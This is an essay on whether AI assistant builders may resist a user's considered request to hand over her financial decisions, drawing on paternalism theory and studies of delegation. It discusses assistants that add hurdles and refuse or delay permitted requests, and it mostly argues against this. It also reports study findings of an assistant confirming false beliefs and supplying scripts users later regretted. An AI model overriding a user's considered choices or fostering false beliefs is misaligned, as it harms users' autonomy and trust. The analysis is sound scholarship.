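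They judge an intervention by its effects on both autonomy and welfare, now and later. They reject well-meant manipulation, which makes people better off at first but leaves them less able to decide. They accept an intervention that makes people worse off at first, because learning takes effort, if it is likely to leave them better off in the long run. They don't recommend increasing people's autonomy if it would only make them miserable, since a paternalist has to aim at the person's welfare. The gains are largest when someone can learn from a decision and will face similar ones again.

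By these criteria, the builders have a good case for encouraging a 22-year-old with a first salary to pay her own bills and choose her own fund for a while, because she has a lot to learn and decades in which to use it. Lena has already managed her money competently for ten years. She would certainly lose her evenings and probably learn very little, so the builders' steering is unlikely to pass the welfare half of the test. Binder and Lades also mention research suggesting that people commit fully to a decision only when they can no longer reverse it. They would still let people reverse their decisions, and Lena needs that option, but a monthly renewal does much more than preserve it, because it makes her reconsider the handover twelve times a year.

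Binder and Lades say that their methods respect the differences between people because each person still makes the final decision. But people also differ in whether they want to decide at all, as Sunstein's examples show, and required choice ignores that difference. Lena has reflected critically and concluded that she would rather not compare funds. Binder and Lades want people to make this kind of reflective decision. Their account therefore gives the builders a reason to help her think about the handover, but little reason to resist it once she has.

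### Autonomy as a threshold

Someone held to an ideal of reflective decision-making could always have reflected more. Lena could have spent two weeks on her request instead of one, or examined her reasons for disliking investment. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann warn that anyone who wants to overrule a person can exploit this. Philosophers have described autonomous people as having a coherent life plan, an authentic set of values or unusual independence from others. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann don't deny that these may be good to have, but they think none of them can determine who has the right to decide. For that purpose autonomy has to be a threshold. Everyone who meets a modest minimum of rationality, self-reflection and self-control has the full right to decide, and far exceeding the minimum doesn't add to it. Otherwise a few exceptionally autonomous people could claim authority over everyone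 else.

They argue that the concept of autonomy can make hard paternalism look soft. Someone who dislikes a choice can raise the standard for autonomy until the choice falls short, then say there was no autonomous decision to override. They see this as a real danger in medicine. Open paternalism has lost much of its respectability there, but people can now invoke the protection of self-determination to defend almost every restriction that paternalism used to support.

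This criticism would apply to Lena's builders if they argued that a truly autonomous person would want to manage her own money. It applies less to Binder and Lades, because they mostly recommend explaining, simplifying and giving people time.

Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann also describe a "paradox structure", very close to the charge against Lena's builders, in which interference restricts a person's right to decide in order to protect that same right. They conclude that the right counts both for and against interfering, not that interfering always defeats itself. One therefore has to compare what a person loses if others stop her with what she loses if they let her act on a decision that wasn't really hers. Her welfare, as other people see it, doesn't enter into the comparison.

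They also ask for concrete grounds to believe that a decision is defective, for example that the person didn't understand it or acted under pressure. It isn't enough that the decision is risky or looks irrational. They are particularly wary of general restrictions that lawmakers adopt because some unidentified people will choose without thinking. They think such rules must at least allow exceptions for people whose decisions are clearly their own. On this view, if the builders made every handover lapse after a month to protect tired customers, they would have to let Lena turn the rule off.

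Most of this concerns states, which, unlike software companies, can punish people. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann also accept that no sharp line separates supporting someone's autonomy from improving her reasoning when she keeps the final decision. So they would have little reason to object to an assistant that gave Lena its opinion and then did as she asked.

The philosopher Joel Anderson objects that a low threshold does too little for people who barely meet it, because many social benefits go to those who are good at deciding. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann reply that theorists have to settle who has the right to decide before they turn to policies that help people exercise it.

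### Helping her decide without getting round her

A boost is help that improves a person's ability to decide without pushing her towards a particular option. The assistant could show Lena how to compare the fees of two funds, write her a monthly statement she can understand in five minutes, or offer a practice week in which she runs the accounts while it checks her work. She can use or ignore these, and the assistant keeps paying the bills either way.

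Offering a boost doesn't seem to be paternalism in Dworkin's sense. He says that laws forcing lenders to state the true rate of interest aren't paternalistic either. They compel the lender, while the borrower only receives information that a sensible person would want, and it would be absurd for her to complain that she has lost the liberty to borrow in ignorance. On Sunstein's broader definition, an unrequested lesson could still count as paternalistic if the builders offered it because they distrusted Lena's judgement. Binder and Lades call their whole programme paternalism, including the information it provides, because its purpose is to make people better off. Whether Lena can decline matters more here than the label. If the assistant made her finish a lesson before it would pay the electricity bill, that would be a hurdle, however good the lesson was.

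Once boosts are an option, the builders also have to say more exactly what they want. If they want Lena to be able to manage her money, a boost can help, and under Dworkin's second limit they should prefer it to a renewal rule or a refusal because it restricts her less. To justify a hurdle, they would need evidence that boosts don't work. If they want her to actually manage her money, a boost won't be enough, since she may learn everything the assistant can teach her and still prefer the handover. They would then have to explain why a capable person should make decisions she doesn't want to make. Schubert's worry about people who stop forming their own character is one possible explanation, but it is weak in Lena's case, because she is giving up fund comparisons to run a choir.

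Lena can also nudge herself. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect*, argue that people can often turn nudges into self-nudges by designing their own surroundings, such as by keeping biscuits on a high shelf. They think this avoids the usual worries about paternalism because people design the nudges they respond to. Lena might ask the assistant to bring her a shortlist of charities every December, since she wants to choose them but knows she would forget. Or she might ask for the handover to lapse every three months so that she has to look at her accounts. The builders would be overriding her request if they imposed that rule, but the assistant would be following it if she asked for the rule herself. Enoch would probably still see a small loss of autonomy, as he does when he keeps chocolate out of his own office, but Lena would have chosen it.

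Lena may change her mind. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore any request to untie him while the Sirens were singing. The crew could rightly ignore his later order because he had foreseen that change of mind. If Lena said in advance that she would try to skip the charities out of laziness, the assistant has some reason to press her in December. It has much less reason if she wants to skip them because her father has just gone into hospital, since she wasn't guarding against that.

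Builders still have some influence over self-nudges, because they decide which ones the assistant suggests and how it describes them. If it suggested ten ways for Lena to stay involved but never mentioned that she could hand everything over for a year, it would be steering her through its choice of options. Boosts have the same weakness, because a lesson on investing can also promote investing.

### Steering for the sake of other people

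So far the builders have resisted Lena's request for her own sake. They might instead worry about what happens when millions of people make the same request.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden seizure of power by AI systems. People influence these institutions partly on purpose, by voting or taking their business elsewhere, and partly because the institutions need human workers, taxpayers and participants. As AI systems take over more work and decisions, institutions may need people less and so have less reason to serve them. Losses in one area may cause losses in another, for example if companies that no longer depend on human workers use their wealth to influence governments. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible.

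The argument is about whole societies, but Lena's handover could be a very small part of what it describes. Charities listen to their donors, who come to concerts, ask awkward questions and stop giving when they are unhappy. If most donors' assistants chose from similar rankings, charities might start trying to rank well instead of listening to donors. The same could happen to banks, shops and newspapers.

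If this is the builders' reason, premise 1 is false and the charge no longer applies. Steering isn't paternalistic either, since, as Arneson notes in his later paper, acting to protect other people's interests is not paternalism. The builders are asking Lena to accept a burden for others, not overriding her autonomy in order to protect it, so they need a different justification.

Lena might agree with them. She might think it would be a pity if nobody chose their own charities any more, but still prefer to hand over her own choice because one donor makes almost no difference. Dworkin describes the same situation in discussing laws that limit working hours. Every employee may want everyone to work less, though each would gain by working longer while the rest went home. A legal limit then carries out a judgement that the employees share but can't act on separately, rather than imposing somebody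 else's idea of their good on them. Dworkin takes the point from Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*.

But a shared judgement of this kind requires a rule that binds everyone, which a single company can't provide. If one assistant insisted that its users choose their own charities, those who disliked this could switch to another. The users who stayed would bear the burden, and charities would hardly notice. So the argument supports a law or an industry-wide agreement more than it supports one company's default, though a company could reasonably adopt the default while it campaigned for the law.

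If Lena disagrees, the builders are using her time for a purpose she rejects. That can be legitimate, as it is with taxes and jury service. But the objection that people are separate now applies fully, whereas it had little force when Lena was meant to benefit from her own burden. The builders are limiting her choices to preserve other people's influence, so they need to show that the burden on her is small, that others share it and that it does some good.

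It isn't obvious that the steering would do any good. Millions of people already leave their investments to fund managers, and people can hand over decisions without giving up influence. An assistant that knew Lena's aims could read a charity's accounts, complain on her behalf and vote her shares, which she may never have done herself. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions respond to people partly because they need them, and complaints from a million assistants wouldn't restore that need. A few companies might also build most of the assistants, which would then tend to act alike. How much influence people would lose probably depends on how faithfully the assistants follow their users' wishes and how much they differ from one another, and nobody knows either yet.

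Even if the danger is real, it gives no reason to return every decision to Lena. Whether she or the assistant pays the electricity bill affects no institution. It makes more sense to return decisions about her gifts, her choice of bank and any votes attached to her shares. The builders would also have to make sure that she really makes these decisions herself, because a charity learns nothing about what she cares about if she approves the first name on a list without reading the list.

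An assistant that resists Lena for other people's benefit also strains its relationship with her. She is its principal and expects it to act for her. If a financial adviser put her money into a local fund because he thought it would help the town, she could fairly complain that he had stopped working for her, even if it did. Some agents do have duties to others that limit what they will do for a client. A lawyer won't lie to a court, for example, but the client can find this out before hiring him.

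The builders therefore owe Lena an explanation before she connects her accounts. They could say that the assistant asks all customers to choose their own charities because the company thinks charities should answer to people, and that this implies nothing about anyone's judgement. She could then argue with them, accept the rule or choose another product. The explanation would also make her less likely to feel insulted, since it wouldn't suggest that she needs protection from herself. If they told her the rule was for her own good, they would be deceiving her as well as burdening her.

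Anyone who steers people to protect their autonomy should give them some evidence that the steering works. Dworkin's rule that the authorities must prove the harm and its probability was meant for paternalistic laws, but it is sensible here too. A company has particular reason to be careful, because a design that keeps customers making decisions also keeps them opening the app, and the company could easily mistake the commercial reason for the public one. No one elected the company to look after people's influence over their institutions, either. If a few firms secretly chose which decisions millions of people should keep, those people would have no say, and the firms would add to the loss of influence they wanted to prevent.

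## What makes a request considered, and who may judge it

The charge against the builders applies only if Lena's request is considered, so they can try to escape it by denying that she thought the matter through. They can also say that, whatever she asked for, she really wants the assistant to keep her making her own decisions. Either reply could be true of some customers some of the time, but it is hard to say when without letting the builders use these replies against anyone whose request they dislike.

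### When a choice is voluntary enough

Liberal philosophers usually ask whether a choice is voluntary. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) is probably the most influential account of voluntariness. On Arneson's summary, a choice isn't fully voluntary if the person makes it under coercion, gets a relevant fact wrong, is too upset to think clearly, reasons badly or hasn't considered it carefully. Few choices are fully voluntary, so Feinberg asked only whether a choice was voluntary enough, and he required more where the harm could be grave or irreversible. Grill's example is that a decision to give up one's life requires a higher degree of voluntariness than a decision to give blood.

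By this measure, Lena's request doesn't need to be very carefully considered. She might lose some money in a poor year, but she can cancel on any day. The standard should be higher if the assistant is about to lock up her savings for twenty years.

She needs relevant knowledge because someone who has the facts wrong may not be doing what she thinks she is doing. If somebody has switched the labels on the salt and the arsenic, a man who reaches for the salt hasn't chosen to poison himself. Likewise, if Lena thought the company would refund any losses, she wouldn't have chosen the handover she was about to get. Feinberg treats mistakes about what matters differently. If a person struggles to make up his mind and settles on the wrong values, the choice is still his, and he has a right to be unreasonable about his own affairs. So the builders may correct Lena about refunds, but they can't call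 her request involuntary just because she ranks her choir above her portfolio.

Taylor challenges the knowledge condition in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing against the common view that ignorance and false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy in making decisions. If he is right, even a badly informed request is autonomous, and the charge protects many more customers than Lena. The assistant could still correct her mistake, since she presumably wants to know, but it couldn't dismiss her request as not really hers.

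Reflection is also a matter of degree, and how much a person needs depends on what she is deciding. Feinberg points out that a bad headache may make someone's consent to something complicated less than fully voluntary, but it doesn't disqualify them from deciding to take an aspirin. Lena in the tired version is partly in this position. Her exhaustion is a good reason to want help with the letter from the bank, so it can't also disqualify her from asking for that help, but it is a poor basis for putting the assistant in charge of everything from now on. The assistant could deal with the letter tonight and ask about the rest tomorrow.

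If a person would stand by her request when asked again, that is best understood as a sign that the request expresses her settled values. This condition doesn't require that she never regret the request. As Arneson explains Feinberg's view, voluntariness concerns the quality of the choice at the time. If Lena makes her request in May with a clear head and changes her mind the following March, the request she made in May was still her own.

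### The man at the bridge

Mill gave the standard example of stopping someone who may not know what he is doing. A man is about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the officer may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Mill leaves the decision to him.

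Feinberg argues that the officer may act before he knows what the man wants, because few people cross rotten bridges on purpose and more do so by mistake. The officer may therefore presume a mistake until he learns otherwise. Cases like this led Feinberg to accept soft paternalism, including temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. But he thought that harm to oneself could never justify a criminal ban on a choice that was voluntary enough.

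He also says that a policeman who sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand may stop him by force. Some panel should then establish whether the choice is really Doe's, without asking whether it is wise. The panel shouldn't make Doe prove that he is calm and competent, because requiring that proof would be "a dubious compliment" to his autonomy. It helps if Doe can give a reason, even a bad one, as long as it is relevant enough to make the act intelligible.

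An assistant that asks Lena once whether she wants the handover uses far gentler means than the officer, though the danger is also much smaller. It might tell her that it will trade without showing her the trades first, and ask if she is happy with that. The question is open if the assistant will act on either answer. Once she says yes, the assistant has no doubt left to settle. If it holds up her request again in June, July and August, it is like an officer who seizes the same man at the same bridge every morning, knowing that the man knows about the planks. To hold up her request again, it would need a new reason for doubt, such as a change in the fees or signs that somebody else is using her account. In the considered version, where she has explained her reasons without prompting, the assistant has little to learn even from asking the first time.

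The builders might claim that most people who hand over their decisions are confused, and so presume that Lena is too. Feinberg warns that statistics support such a presumption for few kinds of conduct. He doesn't apply it even to suicide, because people's motives vary so much that the intention alone reveals little. He thinks the gravity of the harm justifies interfering there in order to inquire. Handing one's savings to a manager is ordinary, and a handover that Lena can cancel doesn't threaten her with very grave harm. Unless evidence about users shows otherwise, the case for asking her is mainly that it takes so little of her time. Feinberg adds that even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless they are dangerous, so nobody should stop a drunk man from walking home along a safe road. Likewise, a request to pay the electricity bill shouldn't be refused just because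 it is muddled.

A few theorists would object even to the officer. Hard antipaternalists hold that an adult's uncoerced choice about his own affairs is his to make, however ill-informed or hasty. Arneson, who doesn't hold this view, thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly. A country may base its economic policy on a delusion without giving its neighbours the right to intervene, so why should a person's sovereignty cover only sensible deliberation? Someone may also be impetuous and proud of it. If Lena makes all her decisions late at night and likes living that way, a question the next morning may irritate her, but an assistant that asks it while already working on her request hasn't stopped her from doing anything.

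### She asked for it earlier

Suppose that in January Lena told the assistant to make sure she kept choosing her own charities, even if she complained. In June, after her week of reading, she makes the considered request, gifts included. The builders can now say that the steering was her own idea.

As Arneson explains Feinberg's doctrine, the present self has authority over the future one. A young woman may decline to save for her old age or run up debts she will later think unwise, and she may also make commitments that limit her later choices. If so, Lena could have bound herself in January. Grill is more cautious. He calls it an open and difficult question when, and for how long, a person may restrain her future self, and he notes that participants in medical research normally keep the right to withdraw.

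The case of Odysseus is easier because he expected the Sirens to destroy his judgement, and they did. Lena's judgement in June is as good as it was in January, so the assistant has two considered instructions from the same person. The later one should normally prevail, as a later will replaces an earlier one. Lena can release the assistant from its promise to hold her to her word, because the promise was made to her and nobody else was relying on it.

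Lena can still bind herself, because she can set conditions for her own release so that not every change of mind counts as one. In January she might have told the assistant to ignore any request to stop unless she repeated it a week later. A request made on a lazy evening in December wouldn't meet that condition, but a considered one in June easily would. She can guard against foreseeable weakness this way without letting her January decision override everything she learns afterwards.

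The builders can also check whether they are relying on Lena's consent by reversing the order of her requests. Suppose she makes a considered request in May to hand over her decisions for a year, tells the assistant not to let her back out, and calmly asks for her decisions back the following March. Hardly anyone would want the assistant to refuse. If the builders would enforce the January instruction but not the May one, their reason can't be that earlier consent binds. They prefer one outcome and are using her consent only when it supports that preference.

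### She is glad afterwards

The builders could also appeal to the test that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden notes that Thaler and Sunstein wanted the person being nudged to make this judgement, not the person who designs the nudge. But the wording doesn't specify when people should make it. The builders could steer Lena for a year, ask her next May, and find that she is delighted to have chosen the hospice herself.

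Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three groups. Some people know beforehand what they want, and the nudge helps them get it. Others have a self-control problem and want help with it. A third group would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or would come to prefer whatever they were nudged into, so the test alone doesn't select a single answer. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein says that people whose preferences the nudge has constructed will be "happy and possibly grateful." He accepts that their gratitude satisfies the test in a sense, but says that the nudge's designers can't claim merely to have followed existing preferences.

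In the considered version, Lena belongs to the first group. She knows what she wants, so the test counts against the steering from the start. The builders can get a different answer only by asking her later, which moves her into the third group. If the assistant steers her, by next May she may be proud of her gifts and think the handover was a silly idea. If it complies, she may look back on a year of music and think of choosing charities as a chore she is glad to be rid of. Each policy passes the test when she judges it afterwards, so passing can't be a reason to choose one over the other. Sugden's rejoinder makes this point more generally, arguing that preferences that depend on the context can't decide which context to adopt, according to the outline *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019). He also complained that Sunstein leaves room for nudgers to pursue their own interests by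 treating welfare as the goal and people's own preferences as a possibly imperfect measure of it.

Her gladness could still be evidence that she lacked relevant knowledge when she made her request in May, if it came from learning a fact. For example, she might discover while choosing that her town's music school is about to close, and say that she would never have handed over her gifts had she known. Her gladness is weaker evidence if she has got used to choosing, or has told her friends so often how rewarding it is that she now believes it. Grill notes that subsequent consent, despite its name, isn't consent. At most it indicates that the person would have agreed beforehand had she been able to, but Lena was able to and asked for the opposite.

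Arneson gives the reverse case. Young people choose to smoke, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. Someone who stops them for the sake of their future selves is overriding a voluntary choice, which makes it hard paternalism even if they thank him at sixty. The builders also can't rely on later thanks, because they have to decide in May what to do about Lena and can only predict how she will feel.

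### She would agree if she reflected

The last claim is that Lena would consent to the steering if she thought about it properly. People often rely on such claims. A doctor gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would surely have agreed to it, and the officer at the bridge could say something similar. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) asks how agreement that nobody gave can justify anything.

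A second puzzle arises if the doctor may go ahead because the patient would have agreed, and she would have agreed because she wants to live. Her wish to live then seems enough to justify going ahead, and her imagined agreement seems to add nothing.

Enoch answers by comparing two unconscious patients who would not have consented to a transfusion, one because she is a committed Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the man and at least more problematic to treat the woman. Her refusal belongs to what she most deeply identifies with, whereas he may regard his fear as a nuisance that he would gladly lose. The doctor has a reason to hold back because the commitment is hers, even if he believes none of her religion, and the reason would be the same if she held a different faith with the same rule. So her hypothetical refusal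 adds something to the reasons behind it. Enoch also thinks the difference would remain even if she woke up perfectly happy to have had the blood.

So hypothetical consent can show whether a treatment fits a person's deep commitments, but it can't replace her sovereignty, or final say. If a father insists on having the salt that his daughter is keeping from him for his health, she can't answer him by saying that he would have decided otherwise under better conditions. Enoch's general rule is to ask why actual consent mattered and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose.

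This sorts Lena's three versions fairly well. In the silent version she hasn't decided anything, so the builders can reasonably ask what someone with her commitments would want and set the default accordingly. When she is tired, her panic about the bank may be like the fear of needles, and delaying the handover until morning offends less against her autonomy. On Enoch's view it still offends a little, since treating the needle-phobic patient against his spoken refusal is worse than treating someone who agrees. In the considered version she has made her own decision, and the builders can't claim to respect her say in the matter by acting on one she didn't make.

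They could appeal instead to Lena's commitments. Suppose that giving has always mattered to her, and that her request does go against something deep in her. Enoch discusses a Christian Scientist who gives in to the wish to live and asks for a transfusion. Enoch thinks the doctors should provide it, though he allows that reasons other than respect for the patient's say may explain this. He also imagines a composer whose score seems to contain a slip. Correcting it may respect the composer's wishes, but if she insists that it isn't a mistake, nobody who corrects it can claim to respect her sovereignty. Likewise, the assistant may tell Lena that her request seems unlike her, but if she then insists, that settles the question.

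The builders also know very little about Lena's deep commitments. Grill distinguishes an estimate of what a particular person would choose, based on her past decisions and behaviour, from an estimate of what a rational and informed person would choose in her place. A company with millions of customers will be tempted to use the second kind. But if it says that Lena would agree because any reasonable person sees the value of managing her own affairs, it has returned to the second puzzle. Its claim about Lena then rests entirely on its own opinion that managing one's own affairs is valuable.

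Even a careful estimate of what an improved Lena would want has to specify how she is improved. She might know everything about fund fees, be rested, have spent another year investing, or have spent that year with her choir. Perhaps the first Lena wants the handover, the third doesn't because she has grown to enjoy investing, and the fourth thinks the answer is obvious. The order in which she learned things could matter too. We can't settle this by choosing the version she would pick on ideal reflection, because the dispute is about which reflection is ideal. She may not even have a complete set of preferences beneath her mistakes. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* observes that Thaler and Sunstein take a person's own "purified" preferences as their standard, although behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of the options and construct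 their preferences when they face a choice. A nudger who appeals to what people truly prefer may therefore be appealing to preferences that nobody has.

Hypothetical consent can still be useful. Nearly every version of the man at the bridge, rested or tired, expert or ignorant, would want to stay out of the river, so it hardly matters which one the officer imagines. But different versions of Lena would want different things, so what she actually said is the best available way to choose between them.

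Builders who find no consent of any kind could stop looking for it. According to Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Danny Scoccia defends a form of hard paternalism because he thinks nothing else can justify the paternalist policies we find plausible and desirable. A company could say openly that it sometimes knows better than its customers how much they should decide. Lena would at least know the company's position, but the company could no longer answer the charge that it was overriding her considered request.

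### Who judges

So far the builders have had to find a real defect in Lena's request. If their assistant also decides what counts as a defect, it can find one whenever that would let it steer her. Begon warns that soft paternalism already permits more interference than it seems to. It can justify stopping people to check on them, banning whole activities because some people take them up without thinking, and acting on a mere risk of harm. Whoever sets the threshold for autonomy may also build in existing mistrust of certain groups, or of people who tend to make certain choices.

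The builders could abuse Feinberg's sliding standard by saying that losing the habit of deciding is a grave harm, so Lena's request to bring it on herself must be exceptionally voluntary. Grill points out that the requirements for giving up one's life may be so strict that nobody can be sure a person has met them. If a year's handover of bills and investments falls under the same rule, no customer will qualify. But the handover is easy to reverse, so by Feinberg's reasoning the standard should be modest.

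The builders might instead treat her wish to stop deciding as evidence that she hasn't thought about it. Grill allows that some acts, such as stepping in front of a lorry, are so senselessly destructive that we immediately assume the person doesn't mean them. But we have to check that assumption against the person's state of mind and circumstances. Someone who keeps calling a choice involuntary only because of its consequences is imposing his own standards of reasonableness, which Grill says may sometimes be permissible but is certainly paternalistic.

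In Feinberg's example, a policeman seizes John Doe, but a panel decides afterwards whether the choice was his own. The assistant would do both jobs, on behalf of a company with a commercial interest in the answer. A decision about an electricity bill doesn't need a panel, but the company can say in advance what the assistant will treat as a defect in a request. It can limit these defects to things Lena can check, such as a false belief about refunds or signs that a caller is telling her what to type. It can let her correct the defect and then treat the matter as closed. It can also ask whether the assistant applies the same test to customers who keep making their own decisions. Most of them have never spent a week thinking about who should choose their funds, and if the assistant questions only the customers who want to stop deciding, it is judging what they chose and not how carefully they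 chose it.

The assistant may still misjudge Lena's request. If it accepts a hasty one, she can cancel the next day, but if it rejects a considered one, she can only explain herself again to the same judge. When no explanation would satisfy the assistant, asking her for one just makes the refusal take longer.

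## Evidence on handing decisions over and on defaults

Lena's week of reading is invented, but builders have to design for real requests. If nearly everybody who asks an assistant to take over is having a bad evening, a design that slows handovers down will rarely override anyone's considered wishes. If most of them have thought about it, the charge against the builders applies to most of their customers. Researchers don't seem to have counted considered requests, but they have measured several related things.

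### What people ask assistants to decide

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the AI assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. One model screened out those that couldn't matter, such as requests for computer code, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

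The authors call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant may mislead someone about the facts, for example by confirming that the neighbours are spying on them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when people leave moral verdicts to it, such as whether a partner is abusive. Action distortion potential, the closest to a handover, arises when they leave it to decide or write things that depend on what they care about, such as a message ending a relationship. Anthropic's own summary gives these approximate rates:

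| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Asking "Should I send this now?" counts as mild action distortion potential, whereas a severe case involves someone handing over many decisions in several areas of life. Low-stakes and technical help counts as none, so help with Lena's electricity bill wouldn't count, though a request to choose her charities might. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 1.2% of those about business and finance.

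Sharma and colleagues found that users whose conversations showed potential for value judgement distortion almost always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. Users whose conversations showed potential for action distortion asked what to say, got a complete script and replied "perfect". Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged. Those who sent the messages themselves still had the final say, but many were only approving what Claude had written.

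Some of these requests were clearly made without reflection. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the potential for disempowerment was higher the more vulnerable or dependent the user seemed. Some users told Claude that they couldn't think for themselves. These people are like the tired Lena, or much worse off. But the ratings don't show how many of the others had reflected, because the model was given one conversation at a time. If Lena finished her week of reading, opened a new conversation and asked the assistant to choose her charities, the model might give her the same rating as someone who asked in a panic.

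According to the paper, deference is neither a sign of disempowerment in itself nor inherently a problem, since adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority. It becomes disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values, and the paper's main concern is cases without informed consent or safeguards. The paper treats lost skills similarly. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered, because she doesn't need that skill to see the world accurately or live by her values. By this standard, Lena could forget how to compare funds without being disempowered, provided the assistant invests as she would want.

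Some users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values in this way made up 0.018% of the total, or about one for every fifty with moderate or severe action distortion potential. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the assistant that wrote it. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048%, and most of these users kept believing it. The study found no cases of users visibly adopting a moral verdict at odds with their own values, but it doesn't treat that as evidence that this never happens.

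Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average, for all three kinds. The share fell below average where the transcript showed that someone had acted on a script or a verdict against their own values. Low ratings are unsurprising there, because Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of the signs of such cases. Users who had acted on a false belief still rated their conversations above average, so a thumbs up is weak evidence that a person would stand by a request if she knew the facts.

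Approval matters beyond the individual user because developers train assistants partly on what people prefer, often using a preference model that learns to predict which of two answers people would rather have. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches. The share of selected answers that were disempowering did not change much as the batches grew. On these prompts, then, training an assistant to score well with the preference model would not have made it much more or less likely to take over people's judgements.

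The paper gives two possible explanations for these results. People may like in the moment what they would later regret, or the results may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The first explanation would give the builders some reason to slow handovers down, but if the second is right, doing so would frustrate a lasting wish. Single conversations can't show which is right. Someone would have to ask the same people a month later whether they would make the same request, which is the test that Lena passes in the considered version.

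### What people give up to keep deciding

Laboratory experiments suggest that people are reluctant to hand over decisions, even when keeping them costs money. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, analysed the choices of 50 people in London who tried to pick the better of two coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others the wrong one lost £10. The experimenters made the outcomes random, so everyone was right half the time and a guess in a round with a £10 prize was worth £5 on average. In the second part, participants could let an algorithm choose for them after seeing its success rate and fee, which both changed from round to round.

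Someone who cared only about money would have handed the choice to the algorithm in half of the rounds, but participants did so in about 29%. They kept the choice in nearly half of the rounds where the algorithm was the better bet, and handed it over in only about 5% of the rounds where it was the worse one. The average participant had an even chance of handing over a winning round only when the algorithm's choice was worth £8.15 after its fee.

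Part of the gap came from overconfidence, since participants thought on average that they were right 57% of the time. A control premium remained after each person's own estimate was taken into account, with people giving up about £2.50 in the winning rounds and £3.53 in the losing ones to choose for themselves. They also judged quite accurately how good their decisions about handing over had been, which suggests that they knew what they were losing. In an earlier quiz experiment cited in the paper, people who could bet on their own answer or a partner's bet on their own 65% of the time, when their beliefs justified doing so 56% of the time.

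These participants paid for the final say itself, since the shapes won at random and nobody could choose well between them. This gives Enoch some support against Valdman, because people seem to value having the say even when it improves nothing, but it doesn't show that they are right to value it. The experiment also left out Lena's main reason for letting the assistant choose, which is to free her evenings. Letting the algorithm choose saved a participant only one click. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the value of choosing to fall when choosing is unpleasant, and they allow that handing over might then have a value of its own.

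Studies of AI assistants have similar findings, though they mostly record what people say they would do. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study with 305 people and 23 everyday scenarios in which an assistant took more or less initiative. Participants broadly accepted "soft paternalism" but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. This suggests that "soft" here means help that stops short of acting, rather than Feinberg's checks on whether a choice is voluntary. A companion paper, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), put 23 scenarios to 272 people and offered degrees of delegation instead of a yes or no. Participants chose partial delegation most often, which would suit Lena if she wanted to hand over her bills but keep control of her gifts.

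In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked what people want from an assistant as it gains more control. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work, with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured and argued for it from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option.

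When asked which adviser they would want to consult, participants chose the last one 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one who agreed with them fully and 29% for the one who agreed only on the option. The researchers had inferred from the questionnaire which option each person's values favoured, and they caution that some participants may simply have preferred the other option. But the result is consistent with people wanting something to think about while the decision is still theirs.

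The participants then considered new tasks and could refuse all three advisers. They refused 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to edit, and 38% when it would act for them. Consulting and acting are the clearest to compare because both used the same six tasks. Participants refused an adviser that would act about as often for personal matters, such as an apology (37%), as for decisions affecting other people, such as dividing a charitable donation (40%). The third of participants with the strongest value priorities refused drafts 41% of the time, against 16% for the third with the weakest. For advisers that would act, this pattern was too weak to support a conclusion.

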